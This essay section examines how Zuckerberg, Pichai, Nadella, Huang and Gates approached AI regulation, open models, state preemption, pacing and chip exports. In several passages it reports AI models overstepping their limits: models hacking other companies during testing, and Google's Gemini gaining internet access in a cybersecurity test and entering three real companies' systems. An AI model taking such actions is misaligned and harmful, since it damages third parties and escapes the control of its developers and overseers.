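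Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to show developers how to comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said it created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, also signed, so releasing weights did not in itself prevent a company from signing. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show compliance another way.

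In 2025 Meta also set up political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to back state candidates who favor the AI industry. By February 2026 it had committed $65 million to such efforts, according to The New York Times. This is the company's own money, unlike the donations by OpenAI's leaders, so it is better evidence of what the company wants. Meta says that conflicting state laws hold back American developers. The spending does not contradict Zuckerberg's forum statement, which dealt only with Congress, but without a federal law, most of the available regulation was at the state level.

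In August 2026, Zuckerberg made his own proposals in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He suggested that developers lend engineers to the government to help secure critical infrastructure, and share new models for government "use and review" while still training them. The sharing proposal is more specific than anything he offered in 2023, and it would give officials a useful head start on finding security flaws. But he designed it to avoid delays. He wrote, in a passage Axios quotes, that "any policy that slows American model releases — even by a month" could endanger American leadership. The order Trump signed that June included a voluntary testing period of about a month.

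He took the same view of the calls for pacing that September. In a post on the 15th, he wrote that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies already faced "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had held back its Muse agent, a model that carries out tasks for its user, for several months to make it safer, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. He also urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, which is a kind of pacing that each company would choose for itself.

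Zuckerberg's main argument in the post was that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the post with the similar views of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Customers reject a product that ignores their instructions, but they have less reason to reject one that harms somebody else, and a criminal would prefer an obedient agent. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, had raised a related problem in August when he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). Those companies were not necessarily customers of the developers whose models attacked them.

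### Safety or commerce?

Zuckerberg may have been keeping his word when Meta retreated from openness. He had said he would reconsider as superintelligence approached, and in July 2025 he wrote that it was in sight. Meta may also have had less to gain by then from giving its models away.

Safety does not easily explain what Meta did in 2026, when it began opening its models again even though Zuckerberg, in August, expected people to be using superintelligence within "the next few years". In 2023 he saw approaching superintelligence as a reason to reconsider openness, but in his 2026 essay he treats it as a reason to spread the technology as widely as possible, so that no one company or government could dominate. For example, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair every system.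 He is less sure about biology, where he calls for "additional humility". Even so, he points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, which is a more careful version of what he reportedly told Harris.

Someone defending the safety explanation could answer that in the interval Meta introduced release thresholds, extra safety training and a board to review releases, as one would expect from a company that was seriously reconsidering. The essay's call for wide distribution is also compatible with closed models, because Meta plans to offer free AI services to billions of people.

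Commercial interests explain more of Zuckerberg's record. In 2024 he said Meta could publish its models because it did not sell access to them, but it later began to charge for Muse. Since then it has given away a small model and a version of a model it had already surpassed. The return to open releases also came at a good time for Meta. Businesses were growing wary of their AI bills, and open-weight models are typically cheaper, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports.

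The Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. On this issue, Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". His position also served Meta's interests, because the principle helps a company trying to catch up more than it helps the leaders.

Either safety or commercial concerns could explain why Meta kept its best model closed, because the most capable model is likely to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable. Meta's return to open releases while its models were becoming more capable is better evidence, and it favors the commercial explanation. Safety concerns may still have affected which models Meta released and how it prepared them.

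### An American standard?

Zuckerberg's argument that America should set the standard for open models has held up better as a warning than as a prediction about Meta. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rival the top American systems, according to BNN Bloomberg. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. In his essay, Zuckerberg cites the incident as evidence that open models make systems more secure. The incident does support that claim, but the essay does not mention that the model was Chinese.

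On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record described their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and says companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. Meta had pulled back from open releases during this period, so it is partly responsible for the shortage of American alternatives. Muse Spark Open had been out for only five weeks, too short to judge whether it could win companies back.

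The chairs call the trend a security risk. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Meta would stand to gain from both. But the chairs warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years, so Meta will have to persuade companies to replace systems that already work.

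## Pichai, Nadella, Huang and Gates: promoting AI while adding safeguards

Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang and Bill Gates have generally wanted government to help spread useful AI and to regulate particular harms.

One argument for this approach is that delaying useful AI can cause deaths. If a tool would catch cancers that doctors miss, people die while it waits for approval, and those deaths are much harder to see than an accident. Another is that many harms come from a particular use of AI. A biased hiring program and a faulty medical device need different rules, and labor and medical regulators already know those fields. The approach works less well when the danger lies in the model itself. No labor or medical regulator is responsible for an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers while its developer is testing it, as happened several times in 2026.

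The four men disagree on many points. In 2023, Microsoft wanted licenses for the most capable models, while Google argued against a new AI agency. By September 2026, Nadella supported pacing and Huang was calling its advocates irresponsible.

### One national rule or fifty state ones

By 2025 the large companies were complaining most about state AI laws. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon urged the Senate to keep the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

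Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote margin suggests. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. But some Republicans had serious objections. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the removal, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI, as KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* notes. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or a legislature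 changed them.

The best argument for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state. A developer cannot easily build fifty versions, so the strictest large state may set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Start-ups have the fewest lawyers to handle differences between state laws. The most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, are also national.

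The best argument against preempting state AI laws is that Congress had passed no comparable law of its own, so the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. States can also act sooner than Congress and try different approaches, and if they copy one another's laws, the patchwork becomes less of a burden. Preemption makes the most sense as part of a federal law that covers the same risks at least as well.

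### Pichai and Google

In his prepared remarks for the forum, Pichai proposed four roles for Congress, according to NBC Bay Area. Congress could support innovation by investing in research and passing immigration laws that attract skilled workers. It could also promote greater use of AI in government, apply AI to large problems such as detecting cancer, and help workers through the transition with an agenda "that benefits everyone". None of these roles would restrict what developers may build or release.

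After the forum, Pichai told reporters that government had to balance the "innovation side and building the right safeguards", Cecilia Kang reported in The New York Times. He did not specify the safeguards. That May, he had written in similarly general terms in the Financial Times that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well.

In June 2023, Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It opposed a "Department of AI", which is close to what Musk would ask for three months later. So when Pichai raised his hand for regulation at the forum, he was supporting regulation by existing agencies.

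In 2024 Google sent the sponsor of California's SB 1047 a letter raising concerns about the bill. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Pichai made the case himself that November, when he told Fox News that state legislatures were considering more than a thousand AI bills and asked how American companies could cope with such varied rules and still compete with China. That count overstates what a developer like Google would have to obey, because many of the bills never pass and many deal with subjects such as deepfakes or government purchasing.

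In a June 2025 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, Pichai said the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe was pretty high, but he was optimistic because people would work harder to prevent one as it became more likely.

Pichai does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports pacing. His colleague Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, endorsed it on 12 September 2026, after Musk had posted "Dario is right" the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that Amodei's essay pointed to "the right path forward", though the details needed work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind joined Anthropic and OpenAI in December in asking for strict limits on AI. Pichai has let Hassabis take a much stronger position than the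 four roles Pichai himself proposed for Congress. This suggests that Pichai tolerates the stronger position, but not that he endorses it.

During a cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access and entered the systems of three real companies. Google said that Gemini stopped each intrusion once it recognized that the systems were real, and that the company did not consider the model misaligned.

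On 29 September Pichai went to the White House, where Google signed the voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. The companies also agreed to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

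### Nadella and Microsoft

Almost nothing Nadella said at the forum is public, and Kang reports no remarks from him or Huang. Microsoft's position at the time is clear, however, because its president, Brad Smith, had published a detailed plan in May 2023.

Smith proposed that a new government agency license the most capable AI models. A developer would notify the government before a very large training run, assess the risks and test the model before release. Data centers running these models would also need licenses, and their operators would have to know who their customers were. Smith also wanted "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, so that people could shut down a system running part of the power grid, for example. He defended licensing before a Senate subcommittee the day before the forum.

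The plan would have put heavy duties on Microsoft, which owns data centers and was OpenAI's main investor, but Microsoft could have met them more easily than most of its competitors.

In May 2025, Smith testified beside Altman at the hearing where Altman rejected prior approval. Smith asked for faster permits for electricity projects, more worker training, and export rules that would help American companies sell AI abroad. He said the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He did not renounce licensing as Altman did, but it was no longer among his main requests.

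Lobbyists for Microsoft supported the moratorium on state AI laws, but the company's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, warned publicly that a ban on regulation would hold AI back. He argued that good rules could speed up progress.

Nadella has spoken mostly about who benefits from AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he warned that the industry would lose society's permission to use so much energy if AI did not improve health, education and business. In June he compared the spread of AI to the early years of globalization and warned that it could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). He did not want a few powerful firms "eating up the economy" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*). Microsoft is one of the world's most valuable firms, but its cloud business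 sells access to models from many developers, so it would gain if no single developer dominated.

In September, Nadella gave qualified support to a deliberate pace for AI, backed stronger safeguards, and said AI is not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and stays under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He also supported the use of AI evaluators, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026).

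The next day, the hosts of the All-In podcast asked Nadella whether the industry really needed to slow down. He said the most important thing was to spread the technology widely and keep many competitors, with both open and closed models. He compared an AI agent that hacks into a system to a bug in a database. If a bug is destroying customers' data, he said, the only choice is to stop and fix it. He recommended continuous monitoring of what agents do, with records that others can audit, and testing by independent organizations. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, includes a transcript.

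Nadella's comparison makes the problem sound more routine than supporters of pacing do, but it could justify a stricter policy. A company that followed the database rule would stop altogether until it had fixed the fault. But knowing when an AI model is fixed is difficult. Engineers can usually trace a database bug to particular lines of code, correct them and check the result. An AI model learns its behavior in training, and Nadella acknowledged in the same interview that AI is still an experimental science whose workings people do not fully understand. A developer might train a model not to break into one kind of system and find months later that it breaks into another.

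Nadella attended the White House meeting on 29 September, but Microsoft is not on Basu's list of companies that signed the accord. By December he was writing about AI costs. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, reports that Nadella's new essay advised businesses to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model. He thinks AI is already capable enough for much office work. If he is right, many businesses would lose little if frontier development slowed, though he did not present this as an argument for pacing.

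### Huang and the warnings of catastrophe

Little is known about what Huang said at the forum, as with Nadella, and Nvidia's stated position in 2023 was much less demanding than Microsoft's. On 12 September, the day before the forum, Nvidia joined the voluntary commitments, which included letting third parties test the security of AI tools and telling users when AI had generated content. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so promises about models affected only a small part of its business.

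Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, testified at the same Senate hearing as Smith. He said that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of thinking and escape their control, was science fiction. He favored rules suited to particular uses of AI. Huang has since made much the same argument more bluntly.

In June 2025 Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI's dangers, and accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That December he told reporters in Washington that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and endanger national security. He called a single federal rule the wisest course but did not describe what it should require.

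He also supports open models. Nvidia publishes its own family, Nemotron, and Huang has praised Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's. He argues that start-ups, researchers and whole countries need models they can adapt. Open models also help Nvidia because the thousands of smaller users who run them mostly buy or rent chips already on the market, while a handful of large AI companies can design their own or bargain for lower prices.

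Shortly before the pacing debate peaked, Trump telephoned Huang onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax. Accounts of Huang's reply differ. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang did not adopt the word and said only that apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* presents him as agreeing with Trump and quotes him as saying "you saw through all of that". Both accounts could be right, since Huang could have praised Trump's judgment without repeating the word. Huang also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

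Huang was less accommodating in a CBS interview that September. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 and suggested that people who warned of it had ulterior motives. On the pace of AI development, Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he said the country should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else". He added that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was safe. That rule is enough for a chip, which does nothing until someone uses it, but not for an AI model that can do harm during testing.

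Huang also argued that safety was mainly an engineering problem, and that companies should answer to existing laws before Congress wrote new ones. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he said of those calling for a slowdown. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." This is a fair description of one of Amodei's requests, an exemption from antitrust law, but it is wrong about OpenAI, which had asked Congress for mandatory rules less than two weeks earlier.

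Huang's certainty is also hard to separate from his interests, because Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. At the eighth Senate forum, in December 2023, Schumer asked the guests to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who attended, told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. But self-interest does not make a forecast wrong, and Huang's was only about 2030. Amodei and Altman have interests too, including a reputation for caution that may help them with customers and regulators.

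At the White House on 29 September, Huang pressed Amodei over his warnings and led the effort to rename AI "super intelligence", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). That day, Nvidia signed the accord, which provides for outside evaluators, and Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI down would be good.

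### Selling chips to China

Huang has campaigned hardest against limits on what Nvidia can sell abroad. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023, a month after the forum, the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too, and Nvidia made an even weaker one, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to sell the H20, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

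The next month Huang called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50%. He argued that Chinese companies had kept developing AI despite the controls, which had given Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, customers and a reason to improve. He said the controls had also cost Nvidia revenue it could have spent on research. He wanted the world's developers, including Chinese ones, to build on American technology.

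Huang got much of what he asked for. In the summer of 2025, Trump allowed H20 sales to resume in return for 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

Those who favor the controls for national security reasons reply that computing power is one of America's clearest advantages over China. The same chips can train models for hacking or military planning, and the seller cannot control how a buyer uses them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had been the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

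Huang can point out that Chinese open-weight models now rival the leading American ones despite the controls. The controls did not stop China, but this does not show how much further Chinese companies would have got with all the chips they wanted. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the H20, even after Washington allowed its sale, because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. This weakens Huang's claim that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Beijing is likely to pursue that aim whether or not Nvidia can sell there, and American chips would fill the gap in the meantime.

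### Gates

Gates brought the concerns of his charitable foundation to the forum, where he suggested that AI could help the hungry, according to Grisales in *Top tech CEOs discuss future of AI on Capitol Hill*. Attendees told Kang that he and Jack Clark of Anthropic also raised concerns about the security risks of open-source AI, which put Gates at odds with Zuckerberg.

Two months before the forum, Gates had set out his views in an essay on his website, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He discussed deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and students who might stop learning to write. He compared AI to the car. After the first crashes, people introduced speed limits, safety standards and driver's licenses instead of banning cars. He also suggested that governments consider a global body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help prevent an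 arms race in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The comparison with cars works for harms small enough to learn from. A society can survive thousands of crashes while it works out the right speed limit, but it may not get another chance to set rules after an engineered pandemic. Gates deliberately set aside the more distant question of AI that could learn any task, but he had not dismissed it. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

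Gates has since become more specific about the dangers of AI. In his annual letter of January 2026, he named two main problems, misuse by people with bad intentions and disruption to jobs. He wrote that terrorists using open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon were now a greater risk than a natural pandemic. He had warned in 2015 that the world was unprepared for a pandemic, and he thought it was again failing to prepare. He called on governments to be deliberate about how AI is developed, governed and used, a much vaguer proposal than his description of the threat.

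Gates expected AI to let people produce far more with less labor. He suggested that societies might shorten the working week or decide to keep AI out of some kinds of work. In his forum remarks, Pichai treated the effect on workers as a transition that government could help them through, while Gates raised the possibility that there would be less work afterward.

Gates still promotes AI's uses in poor countries. That same month his foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million program to bring AI tools to a thousand primary health clinics and their communities in Africa, starting in Rwanda. Such projects depend more on making existing models cheap and reliable than on building more powerful ones, so slower development of frontier models would not necessarily hold them back. It is unclear whether Gates supports pacing. The endorsements Berkowitz describes came from the leaders of the biggest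 AI laboratories, and Gates does not lead one.
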